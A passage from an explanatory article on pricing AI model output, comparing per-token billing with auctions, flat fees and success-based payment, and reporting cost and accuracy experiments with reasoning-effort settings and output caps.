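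The customer may not benefit. In this example, total welfare rises from 80 cents under token billing to $1.15, but the customer's share falls from 55 cents to 50 cents and Provider 1's profit rises from 25 cents to 65 cents. The customer always receives exactly the value that the runner-up offered, so the winner keeps most of the gain when the runner-up is weak.

In the simulations by Artola Velasco and colleagues, customers did better with the auction. The table gives the results in dollars per 1,000 school maths questions.

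| Market | Price, tokens | Price, auction | Buyers' value, tokens | Buyers' value, auction | Providers' profit, tokens | Providers' profit, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine providers, ordinary models | $1.20 | $0.32 | $5.50 | $7.10 | $0.25 | $0.18 |
| Three providers, reasoning models | $0.18 | $0.30 | $7.10 | $7.30 | $0.04 | $0.12 |

In the market with nine providers, the runner-up was nearly as good as the winner, which kept the payment low. Together, the providers earned 28% less, so they might refuse to take part unless the platform brought them new customers. In the market with three providers, the price rose, but customers still gained a little because the best provider answered every question.

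An auction of this kind needs a reliable measure of quality, because a provider that could claim 95% accuracy and deliver 70% would win tasks it shouldn't and be overpaid for them. The platform therefore has to test the answers. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that with such tests, providers earn the most by reporting their quality honestly. Testing is practical for code and questions with known answers, but much harder for advice or essays. It also has to continue after the auction, because a winner with a fixed payment would profit by switching to a cheaper model.

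Everyone must also trust the platform. If it secretly favoured the customer, it could invent a rival bid worth $1.10 and cut Provider 1's payment to 30 cents, which Provider 1 would accept because this still covers its cost. The providers could also collude. If Provider 2 agreed to stay out and the customer had no other option, Provider 1 would receive the full $1.40 and the customer would gain nothing. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and they have not tried the auction with real customers.

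### Limits the buyer sets

Few customers can choose a new payment rule today, but anyone who pays by the token can limit how many tokens a request uses by choosing a lower reasoning effort, capping the output or asking for a short answer. The customer still pays for long answers, and the provider still profits from them.

When a customer doesn't set the effort level, the model uses a default, which varies between models. *The Price of Thinking* recorded several models' defaults in July 2026. The three GPT-5.6 models used medium effort. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all defaulted to high effort, but Opus left extended thinking off while the other two used it. A company that switched models without changing its software could therefore buy a very different amount of reasoning.

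The study's main experiment, on 30 contest maths problems, compared explicitly asking Claude Sonnet 5 for high effort with leaving the setting out, which also gives high effort, so it does not measure what lower effort would have saved. The explicit requests cost about a cent more each and were right 1.3 percentage points more often, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy ran from 2.7 points worse to 4.7 points better. The software also queued each explicit request ahead of its counterpart, so temporary conditions at Anthropic may have caused some of the difference in cost.

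In a small side comparison, GPT-5.4 mini solved four of five problems at both low and high reasoning effort. The average cost was 1.0 cent at low effort and 4.1 cents at high effort. Five problems are too few to show that the extra reasoning was useless.

The choice of model made a larger difference to the bill. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 problems at an average of 2.3 cents per problem, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at an average of 21.6 cents. The two additional correct answers cost about $2.89 each.

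Caps on response length protect customers from the rare request that costs far more than the rest. With effort explicitly set to high, the median Sonnet request cost 4.2 cents and the most expensive cost 58.7 cents. The researcher capped each response at 64,000 tokens, which limited the output charge to 64 cents at Sonnet's price of $10 per million tokens, and no request reached the cap. A cap of 32,000 tokens would have halved the largest possible charge but cut off seven of the 150 requests. Those seven would still have cost about 32 cents each and might have returned no answer.

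Asking a model to be brief mainly affects the text the customer sees. In the 13.68-cent request described at the start, halving the visible answer would save 0.6 cents, while halving the reasoning would save 6 cents. Brevity can also reduce quality, as Anthropic found with its word limits for Claude Code.

Limits are harder to set for agents, which divide a job into many steps. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that a strict limit can waste money by stopping the work before it is finished. They describe a method by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen in which a model estimates the quality that different levels of spending would produce at each stage, such as planning, writing code or testing. An ordinary optimisation program then divides the budget. In tests with budgets of 30 to 80% of an unrestricted run's spending, this preserved more quality than letting a model divide the money directly, and the advantage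 grew as the budget shrank. Such tools help the customer spend a fixed sum well, whatever the provider's incentives.

### The payment rules compared

Replacing per-token prices can remove the reward for longer text, but it often gives the provider more reason to use a cheaper model. Only payment rules based on measured quality discourage both, and they work only as well as the measurement. The table assumes that the provider wants to maximise its profit from the current customer and ignores its reputation.

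| Payment rule | The seller gains by | Who pays for unexpectedly long text | Longer text | Over-reporting | Model substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | Billing more tokens | Buyer | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Per character | Billing more text | Buyer | Rewarded | No gain from false splits, but hidden text remains open to it | Rewarded |
| Flat fee with an allowance | Supplying less | Provider, until the allowance runs out | Discouraged, except for heavy users | Can use up the allowance sooner | Rewarded |
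| Per successful result | Producing more successes | Provider | Discouraged, unless it raises the score | No gain from tokens, but false successes pay | Discouraged if the fee is high enough |
| Auction with quality checks | Offering more quality for its cost | Provider | Discouraged, unless the quality is worth the cost | No gain from tokens | Discouraged while the checks continue |
| Per token, with a buyer's cap | Billing more tokens, up to the cap | Buyer, up to the cap | Rewarded up to the cap | Rewarded up to the cap | Rewarded |
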